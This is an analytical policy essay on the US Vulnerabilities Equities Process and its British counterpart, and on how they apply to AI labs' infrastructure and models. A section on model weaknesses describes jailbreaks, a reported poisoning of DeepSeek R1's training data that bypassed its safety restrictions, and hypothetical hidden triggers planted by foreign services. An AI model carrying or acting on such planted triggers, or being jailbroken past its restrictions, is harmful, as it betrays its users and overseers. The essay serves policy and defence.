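Annex B has no weights or scoring formula, but it works well enough in extreme cases. A flaw in the encryption that most American banks use, with little intelligence value, should go to the vendor at once. The decision to keep a flaw is easy when it affects an obscure messaging app whose few users are mostly members of a terrorist group. But for a flaw in a product that both American companies and foreign ministries depend on, board members have to compare a known intelligence benefit with a guess about future harm. The agency running the operation can show them many reports it produced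 using the flaw, while the defenders can't name the companies that hackers might attack next year. The charter's presumption in favour of disclosure should correct for this imbalance, if the board takes it seriously when an operation is going well.

One question on Daniel's 2014 list was whether the government could use the flaw for a short time and then disclose it. According to Route Fifty's *Would the government have told us about Heartbleed?* (2014), he held that disclosure was in the national interest "in the majority of cases" but could mean losing crucial intelligence. Using the flaw briefly before disclosing it would let the government collect some of that intelligence and still get the flaw fixed.

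### Between telling the vendor and telling nobody

The charter gives the board four other intermediate options.

The government can share a way to reduce the danger without revealing the flaw. Officials might advise companies to turn off a remote-access product's file-transfer feature. Companies that do so are safer immediately, and the government can keep using the flaw against anyone who doesn't get or follow the advice. But attackers who read the advice learn which feature to search, so it is better to send it to a small group than to publish it. Security teams also have to weigh the advice against their other work, and a team that doesn't know why file transfer is dangerous may decide that its staff need it.

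The board can limit the government's own use of the flaw, perhaps to a single important target. This reduces the chance that a victim will detect the exploit and that others will copy it, but not the chance that someone else will find the flaw independently.

Officials can tell American and allied government bodies about the flaw at a classified level. Those bodies can then protect their own networks while private users of the same product stay exposed. Of the four options, this one makes it easiest for the government to feel justified in keeping a flaw secret, because the networks it is directly responsible for are no longer at risk.

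The last option is to inform the vendor by indirect means, which the charter does not define. An allied agency or a friendly researcher could presumably report the flaw as their own discovery. The vendor would fix it, and the original agency would lose its access but might hide that it ever had any. This helps most when the danger is in revealing who knew about the flaw.

### Flaws that never reach the board

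Some flaws bypass this process. The most important exception covers flaws subject to agreements with partners or connected to sensitive operations, and its details are in the classified Annex C. The agency holding such a flaw keeps its own record of it and reports it to the board's chair, while the other members learn only how many exceptions each agency has claimed. Since 2019, Congress has required the Director of National Intelligence to report the number of excluded flaws, by category, every year, but only in a classified report to the intelligence committees.

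A flaw can escape review because of how an agency buys it. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party for a way into the locked iPhone of one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting. It then announced that it couldn't submit the method to the VEP because it had bought the use of the tool without the rights to the technical details. This can happen without bad faith by the agency, since a seller who can sell the same flaw many times has good reason to keep the details. Still, the terms of a purchase can determine whether a flaw is disclosed, which is the decision the VEP exists to make.

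The 2010 policy left it unclear whether agencies could skip the process for purchased flaws in general. In *Ex-White House Officials Criticize Vague Rules Around Disclosure of Hacking Tools* (2016), The Intercept read the redacted text as exempting them and asked Jim Baker, then the FBI's general counsel, who called it "a legitimate thing to ask about". The legible text exempts flaws from open, unclassified research that the government funds, which is much less alarming, but censors blacked out several neighbouring items. Congress later required yearly reports on certain flaws that intelligence agencies buy, though the U.S. Code's *Annual reports on certain cyber vulnerabilities* provides for them only through 2026.

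Another exception lets security researchers and staff responding to a break-in take a flaw they find straight to the vendor, without involving the board, if they intend to disclose it quickly. For example, a government analyst responding to an attack on a hospital doesn't have to wait weeks while other agencies consider whether to use the flaw.

The charter also excludes bad configuration, misuse of a product's normal features, and products that never had any security. Vendors can't patch these in the ordinary way. If an agency notices that a company has left a database open to the internet, it can tell the company immediately or keep quiet, without a board reviewing the decision.

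Each agency judges for itself whether a flaw meets the threshold. Congress required the Director of National Intelligence to report which official in each intelligence agency makes this judgement, and how. This gives the committees someone to question, but it doesn't give the board's other members a way to find out about a flaw that an agency wrongly kept out of the process.

### When an attack is under way

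Two provisions let defenders move faster than the normal timetable.

The charter doesn't stop agencies from protecting their own networks or from warning an organisation under active threat from a malicious cyber event. The 2010 version of this clause protected only warnings to government bodies whose systems an intruder was already penetrating. Since 2017, an official who sees hackers entering a private company through a restricted flaw has been able to warn the company without first winning a vote. The clause doesn't create a duty to warn, and the rules on classified information and sources still apply. It is also unclear how early the clause takes effect, because a company that a foreign service plans to attack in three months may not count as under active threat.

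Under the other provision, if an agency learns that somebody is maliciously exploiting a flaw the board has already decided to restrict, the case reopens by the next business day. This is probably the best safeguard in the charter, because it responds to evidence of actual harm instead of waiting for the annual review. But it only works if the government notices the exploitation. A capable foreign service using a zero-day will try hard not to leave traces, and victims who don't know the flaw exists have no particular reason to look for its use. The government may therefore get evidence about the most dangerous attackers late, or not get it at all.

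### Who sits on the board, and the NSA's role

The ten permanent members of the ERB are the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. The Justice Department's delegation includes the FBI, and the Defense Department's includes the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. Other agencies can join when they have a stake in a particular flaw, but vendors and their customers are not members.

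It is hard to tell whether this membership favours disclosing flaws or keeping them secret. Commerce, Treasury and Energy look after industries that suffer when hackers find a flaw, and Homeland Security has a large defensive mission. But Homeland Security also includes the Secret Service, which investigates crimes and may want a way into a suspect's phone. The NSA likewise both defends systems and exploits flaws to gather intelligence.

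The charter put the White House cybersecurity coordinator in charge of the process. Joyce, who held that post in 2017, had run the NSA's main hacking unit, so he knew how useful the flaws were and how others might abuse them. The White House abolished the post in 2018, and under the charter the job passes to an "equivalent successor".

The NSA is also the secretariat, which circulates the cases, keeps the records and writes the annual report. Critics have objected to this for years, since the NSA is probably the agency with the most to lose from disclosure. In 2016, Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, two former White House cybersecurity officials, recommended moving the job to the Department of Homeland Security. The PATCH Act, a bill in Congress the following year, would have made that department chair of a board established by law. The 2010 policy gave the secretariat's work to the NSA's defensive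 branch, the Information Assurance Directorate, and required it to remain neutral. The NSA merged its defensive and offensive branches in 2016, and the 2017 charter names the NSA without specifying a branch.

Defenders of the arrangement can reply that the secretariat has no extra vote, and that few other agencies have the secure systems and technical staff to handle working zero-days. Joyce stressed that agencies with protective missions take part in every discussion, and promised that annual reports would let people judge the results. *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017), from New America, which had long pressed for reform, welcomed the new openness.

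The NSA does have an advantage, as critics say, but moving the secretariat wouldn't remove much of it. The agency that finds a flaw decides when it is ready to submit, writes the first recommendation, and knows more than the other participants about what the flaw can do. If the NSA finds most of the flaws, it would keep those advantages even if the secretariat moved. Independent inspection of the records would probably help more. A 2022 amendment required the Director of National Intelligence to publish yearly totals of flaws disclosed and flaws known to have been patched, but not of flaws the government keeps.

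### The British process

In 2017 Joyce claimed that no other nation had a process as transparent as the American one. On 29 November 2018, Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, and its defensive arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published the British process (GCHQ, 2018). The *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*, from IPCO, the watchdog that inspects British surveillance, describes three bodies. A technical panel of intelligence experts examines a flaw. An Equity Board, usually chaired by someone from the NCSC, can bring in other departments. An oversight committee under the head of the NCSC checks that the process is working and takes cases that the board passes up. All three start by assuming that disclosure is in the national interest, and GCHQ keeps a flaw only for what IPCO's *The Equities Process* calls a "clear and overriding national security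 benefit". Like the United States, Britain reviews every retained flaw within twelve months.

The main difference is that the chief executive of the NCSC makes the final decision, which SecurityWeek compared to giving the key role in America to the FBI. That comparison makes the British system sound slightly more independent than it is, because the NCSC is part of GCHQ. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, speaking for a group of technology companies, complained that nearly all the people deciding came from the intelligence community. In Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*, Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, countered that if the defenders left GCHQ, the spies would keep looking for flaws, and the defenders would see fewer of them and have less say. Flaws that outsiders report to the NCSC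 are exempt from the process, and Townsend noted in a separate SecurityWeek article that the NCSC promises to disclose them, so researchers can report flaws without worrying that they are giving GCHQ flaws to exploit.

Britain has better outside scrutiny than the United States. IPCO's inspectors visited GCHQ twice in 2019 and watched an Equity Board meeting. They found careful decisions about individual flaws, but IPCO questioned whether GCHQ was assessing the combined risk of all the flaws it had kept secret. That is a good question for the American board too, since a hundred separately defensible decisions to keep a flaw secret could add up to a level of risk that nobody would have approved. IPCO's oversight has had a legal basis since December 2022, but the *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) lists the equities process among the duties the commissioner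 took on without additional funding.

Even so, the British public can learn very little about actual cases. The Record found a rare mention of one in a parliamentary committee's report, which described an incident that GCHQ investigated in late 2022. GCHQ concluded under its equities process that it had "no option" but to act on an unacceptable cybersecurity risk, though the report has asterisks in place of what it did.

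## How the process fits the systems an AI lab runs

The VEP charter dates from 2017 and doesn't mention AI. It still covers most of the software between an intruder and a lab's model weights, because labs buy or download most of it. It fits less well when a lab wrote the code or when the weakness is in a model. Even after the board decides to disclose a flaw, a lab can wait months for a fix.

### The layers around the weights

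Intruders often get in by using someone else's login. Staff connect to a lab's machines through remote-access software, and an identity system checks who they are and what they may open. NVIDIA's *Security and Identity Management*, which covers AI cloud platforms, requires services such as storage to look up users and their groups in a central directory when deciding who can read a file. An intruder who can edit that directory could add a stolen account to the group that handles the model weights.

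A less familiar route goes through the server hardware. Most servers contain a smaller computer called a baseboard management controller, which lets technicians restart or repair the machine remotely even when it is switched off. It runs beneath the operating system, so ordinary security software has trouble detecting it. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) groups these controllers with the software that assigns work and updates firmware, and warns that a compromise of this management layer can spread across a whole cluster.

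Hypervisors and containers divide a server so that several jobs can share it without reading each other's data. A flaw in either might let code from an unimportant experiment break out and reach a job that is using the weights.

Accelerators are the specialised chips that train and run models, and the rest of the server controls them through software called a driver. Weights usually sit unencrypted in an accelerator's memory while it computes, so an intruder who controls the driver may be able to read them. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for defending against the most capable states, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) want accelerators that can lock out a compromised server. They found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still relied on the server's main processor for part of that protection.

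The cluster scheduler assigns jobs to machines and needs permission to start code on thousands of servers. Many of those jobs save checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model in training. A lab needs checkpoints to recover from a crash, but each one is also a portable copy of the model.

Finally, an inference server loads a finished model and answers users' requests. It has to hold the weights while accepting input from strangers, so an intruder who finds a flaw there may not need to break into any of the other layers.

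Vendors patched serious flaws in several of these layers in 2025. One was in MegaRAC, the management-controller firmware that AMI supplies to server manufacturers. According to the *CVE-2024-54085* entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), an attacker could bypass the login remotely. In June, CISA, the cybersecurity agency within Homeland Security, added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are exploiting. Eclypsium, the security firm that disclosed the flaw, noted in *A Historic First* that it was the first management-controller flaw on the list. No AI lab has publicly reported being a victim.

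In the other example, which concerns AI more directly, researchers at the security company Wiz found a chain of three flaws in Triton, Nvidia's open-source inference server. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerabilities Found in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server* reported that an outsider with no account could potentially use them to take full control of the server and steal its models. Researchers had found a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit only two weeks earlier.

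### What the charter covers

The charter applies to open-source software and commercial products, which it defines to include hardware and free products. It also covers industrial control systems, such as those that run a data centre's power and cooling. An intruder could use a cooling system to halt a training run, though probably not to copy the model's weights.

| Layer | Usual supplier | What a flaw could give an intruder | Fit with the VEP |
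|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access and identity | Commercial vendors | The access of any employee | Good |
| Server management controllers | Firmware makers, through server manufacturers | Control beneath the operating system | Good, but a fix has to pass through two companies |
| Hypervisors and containers | Commercial vendors and open-source projects | Other jobs on the same server | Good |
| Accelerator drivers | Chip makers | Weights in the chip's memory | Good |
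| Cluster schedulers | Open-source projects, or the lab | The power to run code across the cluster | Good for the public version, poor for a lab's own changes |
| Inference servers | Open-source projects, or the lab | The weights and users' requests | Good for the public version, poor for a lab's own changes |
| Internal tools | The lab | Whatever the tool can reach | Poor |

The last row fits the charter's definition of a vulnerability better than it fits the questions in Annex B. The definition covers any weakness in an information system, including hardware design and internal controls, so it includes flaws in a lab's private code. But the U.S. government wrote the Annex B questions for commercially available products that a private vendor sells, distributes or supplies. A lab is both the vendor and the only user of its internal tool, so questions about how widely people use the product,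 or how many of them will install a patch, have trivial answers.

For an American lab, this may not do much harm. If nobody abroad runs the tool, an agency has no operation to protect and little reason to keep the flaw secret. The exception would be if a foreign developer had stolen the code and was running it, because American spies might then want the flaw left unfixed.

Agencies may also find such flaws while helping a lab. President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) calls for partnerships with willing companies to secure advanced AI, and suggests joint exercises in which testers attack the systems. If an NSA tester finds a flaw in a lab's tool and immediately reports it to the lab, the VEP no longer applies because the vendor knows about the flaw. The VEP charter acknowledges that nondisclosure agreements with private partners can limit what the government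 does with a flaw, so the lab could try to settle in its contract how the government handles flaws its testers find.

Other labs might never hear about that flaw, even if their own engineers had made the same mistake. OpenAI's policy (2025) is generally not to reserve CVE identifiers, the standard public labels for software flaws, for problems on its own servers. This is reasonable, because customers have nothing to install, but it means a lab can fix a serious design error and leave no entry in the public catalogue for its competitors to learn from.

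The exclusion for bad configuration probably matters more. A storage system that holds checkpoints may run fully patched software and still be open to everyone in the company. The charter also excludes the discovery that a product has no security by design, and some AI infrastructure comes close to that description. Ray, an open-source program for spreading AI work across many machines, shipped without a login on the interface for submitting jobs. The security firm Oligo reported in 2024 that attackers were taking over exposed installations. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed that the missing login was a vulnerability, because it had designed Ray to run inside a trusted network. An agency that had noticed the problem first and accepted Anyscale's view would have had no reason to submit it to the VEP.

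### Weaknesses in the model itself

No public official text settles whether the VEP covers jailbreaks, poisoned training data or distillation. The answers below are inferences from the charter's definitions and from how companies classify the same problems.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its restrictions. Companies mostly keep jailbreaks separate from software flaws. OpenAI leaves them out of its CVE policy and directs people to report them through other channels. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a jailbroken model is applying its training as usual, and that the surrounding application is at fault for failing to detect or limit hostile prompts. NVIDIA also publishes models, so it has some interest in that conclusion. Academic usage is looser. For example, *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) discusses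 jailbreaking, data poisoning and model extraction under the heading of AI vulnerabilities.

The charter's definition is closer to the academic one, because it includes any weakness that could affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. A prompt that makes an AI agent hand over its user's files would seem to qualify, while a prompt that produces a rude poem would not. But the charter also excludes the misuse of available features to make a device operate in a non-standard way, and a government lawyer could describe almost any jailbreak that way. An agency that can make a foreign ministry's AI agent reveal its files has an operational reason to keep the prompt secret, even though American companies may be running the same model. If the agency's lawyers decide that a jailbreak isn't a vulnerability, other departments have no opportunity to object.

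The argument for a CVE is stronger for poisoned training data. Nvidia treats deliberate poisoning as the one case in which a model might deserve its own CVE, because the damage is in a particular set of weights that people can identify and track. Banerjee and Aarne describe a real example, in which a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1, which gave users a way around the model's safety restrictions.

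If an American agency learned that a foreign service had planted a hidden trigger in a lab's model, the trigger would fit the charter's definition of a zero-day quite closely. Fixing it would be harder than patching a program, since the lab might have to withdraw or retrain the model. The agency would probably have learned of the trigger by spying on the people who planted it, so the need to protect that source could delay the warning even if every board member wanted to disclose. Poisoned text that is on a website but that no lab has used yet is harder to call a flaw in a product. It is more like a foreign plan, and a warning about it would be ordinary threat intelligence.

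Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, fits the charter worst. NSPM-11 calls for help against "malicious distillation attacks", but a vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker uses, not the attack itself. Someone distilling a model mostly asks it questions and collects the answers, as paying customers do. Nvidia locates the weakness in the service's access controls. A bug that let the attacker avoid the service's limits on queries could go through the VEP like any other, but the distillation campaign itself almost certainly couldn't.

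Agencies don't have to keep these problems secret just because the VEP leaves them out. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that agencies prioritize sharing information about AI vulnerabilities with companies, Cybersecurity Dive reported. This policy helps labs, but it sets no deadline and provides no board to hear a department's complaint.

### The wait between vendor and lab

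When the government discloses a flaw to a vendor, a lab that uses the product usually learns of the flaw only when the vendor releases a patch. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, points out that the VEP addresses only whether the vendor knows about a flaw. The process does not guarantee that a fix will be ready or that anyone will install it.

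The 2025 Triton flaws give an idea of the delay, although private researchers found them and the VEP wasn't involved. Wiz told Nvidia about the flaws in May, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Triton Vulnerabilities Could Let Attackers Hijack AI Inference Servers*. The public record in *CVE-2025-23319* (2025), from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, dates from 6 August. For more than two months, Nvidia knew that attackers might be able to steal models from Triton servers, while most of the people running those servers did not. Such a delay is normal and usually wise, because publishing a flaw before the patch is ready helps attackers.

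The management-controller flaw took longer to fix because the firmware passed through two companies. AMI released its patch on 11 March 2025, and server manufacturers then had to adapt it for their own machines. By 25 June, 106 days later, attackers were using the flaw and some companies were still waiting for complete patches, according to Network World.

During such a wait, the VEP protects a lab less than it might expect, because agencies don't need the board's agreement to use a flaw that the vendor knows about. While the lab waits for a patch, American agencies could be using the same flaw abroad, perhaps leaving traces that a foreign service could find and use to copy the attack.

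Maintainers of open-source software usually fix flaws in public, so a skilled attacker can study the fix before labs have installed it. A lab that has modified the software also has to adapt the fix to its own version, which might take its engineers a few more days.

Mitigation advice could protect labs sooner. The charter makes the submitting agency responsible for exploring such measures whatever the board decides, and allows the agency to involve people outside the government. If a flaw affected management controllers, officials might urge labs to move them onto a separate network with very few authorised users. The Foundation for American Innovation already recommends this publicly, so the advice wouldn't reveal much to anyone who intercepted it, unless officials made it sound unusually urgent.

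### A flaw in cluster software

The considerations in Annex B can pull hard in opposite directions when AI labs are the main users of a product. Imagine that the NSA finds a flaw in a program for managing large clusters. Only 40 organisations use it, and 36 of them are AI developers: 20 in the United States, six in allied countries and ten in rival states. The other four are universities and a government supercomputing centre. Anyone with an ordinary employee's access to the cluster can use the flaw to run code on every machine in it. (The product and the numbers are invented.)

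The first defensive question is how widely people use the product, and only 40 organisations use this one. A board member who has just dealt with a flaw in an email program used by 200,000 companies might see little reason to hurry. The flaw is also less dangerous than one that works from anywhere on the internet, because the attacker needs a foothold inside the lab.

The answers to the questions about reliance and severity, however, favor disclosure. A lab that runs its training through this program depends on it for nearly everything it wants to protect. One successful attack could give a thief the weights, the checkpoints and the training code, or let a saboteur alter a model as it trains. The attacker would need a foothold first, but a foreign intelligence service can get one by recruiting an employee or stealing a login.

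The board would have to guess whether somebody else will find the flaw. Few people study a program with 40 users, but Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing the pace at which people discover flaws. A rival developer with good models and a copy of the code can search it for flaws.

A patch would probably work well here. Forty organisations with capable engineers can install one much faster than 200,000 ordinary companies. Some labs may hesitate to interrupt an expensive training run, but they could install the patch at the next planned stop. Without a patch, an attack might go unnoticed, since the Foundation for American Innovation doubts that ordinary monitoring can keep up with the volume of traffic inside a training cluster.

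The board then considers what the government could do with the flaw. No public inventory lists the software that foreign AI developers run, but much of the software for large clusters is open source, so they probably use much of the same software as American labs. In this example, the flaw would give the government access to the systems of ten foreign developers.

NSPM-11 makes that access more valuable. In section 4(e), Trump directed the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collection and analysis of foreign AI that threatens American security or competitiveness, across the "AI technology stack". The memorandum defines the stack to include servers, accelerators, networking, data pipelines and models, which is roughly what a cluster manager controls. Since June, an agency has been able to cite a presidential instruction instead of having to argue that a foreign AI developer is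 a high-priority target. This strengthens the case for keeping a vulnerability secret, although Trump did not change the VEP's criteria or its presumption in favour of disclosure.

The commercial and international questions favour disclosure. In section 4(c) of the same memorandum, Trump told agencies to build voluntary partnerships with American companies to protect advanced AI. Companies would be less willing to join if they learned that the NSA had left 20 of them exposed to break into ten rivals. The governments of the six allied developers would want an explanation.

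Careful boards could disagree, but disclosure looks like the better choice. Most of the leading labs are American, so the United States probably has more to lose from this flaw than to gain. There would be a good case for keeping the flaw secret if it existed only in an old version that American labs had abandoned and foreign labs still used.

The board could keep the flaw and quietly advise the 20 American labs to change a setting, which might work for a few weeks but would be hard to sustain over a year. Officials could phone all the labs in a day, but engineers change employers and compare notes, and one of them might add the safer setting to the public version of the program. The charter also tells officials to consider both current and near-term conditions. A cluster that is training a minor model today could hold the most valuable weights in the country by the next annual review.

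### Who speaks for the labs

AI labs have no seat on the Equities Review Board, so they depend on a department to describe how a flaw could harm them. Three departments could plausibly do this.

The Commerce Department deals with American industry and includes NIST, which writes many of the technical standards labs use. It also manages export controls, which the administration used against Anthropic in June, so labs may not want to tell it everything about their weak points. Homeland Security, through CISA, has the clearest duty to defend private networks, but it also has to represent hospitals, pipelines and water companies. The Energy Department may understand the problem best, because its national laboratories run some of the world's largest supercomputers and face similar risks from cluster software.

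NSPM-11 supports that choice to some extent. Of these three departments, section 4(c) puts only Energy in charge of the partnerships with AI companies, alongside the Department of War (the Defense Department's new name), the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA. The NSA and the DNI are therefore supposed to help protect American labs while also collecting intelligence on foreign ones. They will know more than anyone else about both sides of a case like the cluster flaw, and will have the strongest reason to keep the flaw secret.

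When Britain published its equities process in 2018, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry group, asked for it to include representatives of industry and non-governmental organisations. The idea is less strange now, since the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws operates "in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry" (Mayer Brown, 2026, quoting the order that created it). But the clearinghouse exists to get flaws fixed, whereas a company representative on the equities board would hear about flaws that the government meant to exploit, some of them in products made by the representative's employer or its competitors. Few agencies would bring their best discoveries to such a board, and agencies might look harder for exceptions that let them avoid it.

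A cleared official assigned to represent AI labs would draw fewer objections. This person could come from Energy or Commerce and would mainly supply facts. If the board asked who relies on a cluster manager, the official could answer, for example, that 20 American labs do and that they keep their weights behind it. At present an agency might have to call a lab to find out, and asking whether the lab runs a particular program is a fairly strong hint that something is wrong with that program.

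Labs could avoid that problem by giving the official a list of the products they depend on in advance. Thiergart and colleagues already want labs to keep an inventory of suppliers ranked by how critical they are, so a lab that followed their draft would have most of the information ready. The combined list would be very useful to a foreign service planning a break-in, so the government would have to guard it closely. Labs might reasonably refuse to give their lists to a department that also runs offensive operations.

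A better-informed board would probably disclose more flaws like the one in the cluster manager, because it would be less likely to assume that a flaw affecting few users does little harm. The representative would still have only one voice among ten departments and agencies, and could do nothing about an open storage system or a distillation campaign, since neither would come before the board.

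## Whether keeping a flaw secret is worth the risk

When the Equities Review Board keeps a flaw secret, it is betting that nobody hostile will find the same flaw while the government is using it. Researchers call such an independent find rediscovery. If rediscovery is rare, telling the vendor gives up good intelligence and makes AI labs hardly any safer. If it is common, a lab may be running software that a foreign intelligence service can already break into through a flaw American officials could have had fixed.

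For years people argued about whether keeping a flaw secret is worth the risk, with almost no data. Two studies from 2017 supplied some and are still the usual starting point, though they are dated because they predate AI bug-finding.

### Two measurements from 2017

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied a kind of data outsiders rarely see, a private research group's collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016, and checked which of the underlying flaws had become public. On average, a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years after the group found it. A quarter became public within about 18 months, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years.

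RAND researchers Ablon and Bogart also estimated what share of a stockpile outsiders would find and disclose in a given time. The median was under 1% over 90 days, about 5.7% over a year, and 40% over the full 14 years.

The average life of 6.9 years and the annual risk of 5.7% are inconsistent if every flaw runs the same risk every year, because a constant 5.7% would give an average life of more than 17 years. If a quarter of flaws are lost within 18 months, a new flaw has roughly a 17% chance of being lost in its first year. The 5.7% is probably lower because a stockpile contains many old flaws that have already survived the risky early period. Ablon and Bogart noticed that when outsiders did find a flaw, they tended to find it early. Some of the early losses may have had causes other than discovery by outsiders, but an agency deciding about a flaw it found last month should probably use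 a number closer to 17% than to 5.7%.

The board would also like to know which flaws are likely to stay hidden. Ablon and Bogart tested the type of flaw, the platform and whether the source code was open, and none clearly predicted how long a flaw stayed secret. They had usable dates for only 127 exploits, though, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used public bug records instead. It covered 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and the encryption library OpenSSL. A flaw counted as rediscovered if two independent parties had reported it. The rediscovery rate was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. OpenSSL's rate was 3.5%, but that was based on only two duplicates.

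These are the revised figures from October 2017. The first version, three months earlier, gave higher rates for the two browsers, partly because many of the Chrome reports it counted as duplicates came from Google's own automated testing or from one person reporting twice. In that version, Herr and colleagues also estimated that rediscovered government flaws might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. They dropped that estimate in the revision, and it is no longer safe to rely on.

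The gap between the two studies is widest over short periods. Within three months, 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws had a second finder, against less than 1% in the RAND collection. Much of the gap comes from differences in the kinds of flaws studied. Somebody had built an exploit for every flaw in the RAND collection, and Ablon and Bogart thought the collection fairly representative of what a sophisticated state might hold. The public records include many bugs that would be hard to exploit, and people often find those with automated tools that anyone can run. The counting methods also differed. Herr and colleagues counted every case in which any two parties, including Google's own staff, reported the same bug, while Ablon and Bogart counted only cases in which the public found a flaw that one private group already had.

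Neither study could detect someone who found a flaw and kept quiet about it. If a foreign intelligence service finds a flaw and uses it only against AI labs, Google receives no duplicate report and no one publishes a security advisory. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* similarly criticized RAND for measuring how often zero-days become public, which isn't quite what most worries critics of stockpiling. The RAND figure is the better guide to the flaws the NSA keeps, but it is more of a minimum than an estimate.

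### What the government has counted

The government could answer much of this question itself, because it knows which flaws it is keeping and can see when one appears in a public advisory or in someone else's attack. So far, figures for only one year are public.

According to ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, agencies disclosed 39 flaws to vendors or the public through the VEP in fiscal 2023. Of these, 29 were new to the process, and the board had kept the other ten secret in earlier years. ODNI could not say how many vendors then patched the flaws, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information. No figures for a later year appear to be public. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* pointed out that ODNI should have published counts since 2018.

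The appendix doesn't say how many flaws the board reviewed, how many it kept, or how many never reached it because of an exemption, so it doesn't show how often the board chooses secrecy. Officials have previously said they disclose more than 90% of the flaws they review. If that was true of new cases in 2023, the 29 disclosures came from about 32 flaws and the board kept about three. But that year it also released ten flaws it had kept earlier, which at that rate would be more than three years' worth. The board may have released an unusual number of old flaws in 2023, or it may once have kept a larger share than the 90% figure suggests. Fortune (2016) reported an estimate by Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher, that the NSA held dozens of flaws. He had expected hundreds, and had only moderate confidence in the lower number.

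ODNI did not explain why the board released the ten reconsidered flaws. They are direct evidence of rediscovery in a real government stockpile if the board had caught somebody else using them, but not if the agencies had simply found better tools. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who published the appendix, complained to Zero Day that the public also can't tell how often offensive agencies outvote defensive ones.

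### EternalBlue

An enemy can also learn of a secret flaw by stealing the tool that exploits it. This happened with EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for a flaw in how Windows shares files over a network. Former officials told *The Washington Post* in 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years and that the intelligence it produced was extraordinary. Some of them had worried about what would happen if it leaked.

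In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began releasing NSA hacking tools. The NSA reportedly warned Microsoft about the flaw that one tool, EternalBlue, exploited, and Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. On 12 May an attacker that the American and British governments identified as North Korea released WannaCry, ransomware that used EternalBlue to spread from machine to machine. It reached about 150 countries within days, and English hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. In June, Russian military hackers used EternalBlue and stolen passwords to spread NotPetya, which caused damage that the White House estimated at $10 billion.

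Defenders of the NSA can say that Microsoft had released the patch two months before WannaCry struck, and that anyone who had installed it was safe from the worm. Critics can answer that far fewer machines would have been vulnerable if the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw five years earlier. Both points are right, but for an AI lab the date of the patch matters more than the date of the worm. A lab with competent staff would have installed the March patch within days, so it would have been exposed in the months before, when thieves had the exploit and no one else outside the government knew there was anything to fix.

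Rediscovery rates don't account for theft. In a footnote, Herr and colleagues observed that other people had already found one of five serious flaws in the Shadow Brokers' release, which would be a rate of 20%, but they warned against drawing strong conclusions from five cases. Unlike a rediscovery, a theft can expose many flaws at once, so the damage grows with the size of the stockpile.

Using an exploit can also reveal it. Symantec, a security company, reported in 2019 that a Chinese hacking group had been using a version of some NSA tools at least a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed them from an American attack it had observed. An agency is therefore most likely to lose a flaw in this way if it uses the flaw constantly, and those are the flaws it most wants to keep.

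### When keeping a flaw stops paying

Suppose the chance that somebody rediscovers a flaw in any one year is r. The chance that nobody rediscovers it for t years is then (1 − r)^t, so the chance that somebody does is 1 − (1 − r)^t. Over three years, RAND's annual rate of 5.7% gives a 16% chance of rediscovery. An annual rate of 18%, which is near the top of the range in the public bug data and close to the estimate above for a new flaw, gives 45%. A rate of 50%, which is a guess at what AI might do, gives 88%.

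The same formula can account for theft. If the flaw also has a 5% chance of leaking each year, the three-year risk at RAND's rate rises from 16% to 28%.

A government should keep a flaw secret only while the intelligence it yields in a year is worth more than the chance that an adversary exploits the flaw that year multiplied by the loss that would result. The loss should include only what disclosure would have prevented, since some customers never install patches and some attackers would get in another way.

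The hard part is putting a price on intelligence. Tierney, Wilson and colleagues offer a rough substitute in *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*. They estimate that keeping at least five cyber weapons working would cost $125 million to $375 million over five years, or $5 million to $15 million a year for each. This is the cost of having a working weapon, not its value. But if an agency can replace a lost exploit for that much, it loses little more than the money by disclosing the flaw.

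In the table, a flaw is worth $10 million a year and half of all rediscoveries lead to hostile use. The one-half figure is invented.

| Yearly rediscovery rate | Chance of rediscovery within three years | Yearly chance of hostile use | Loss above which the government should disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 16% | 2.85% | about $350 million |
| 18% | 45% | 9% | about $110 million |
| 50% | 88% | 25% | $40 million |

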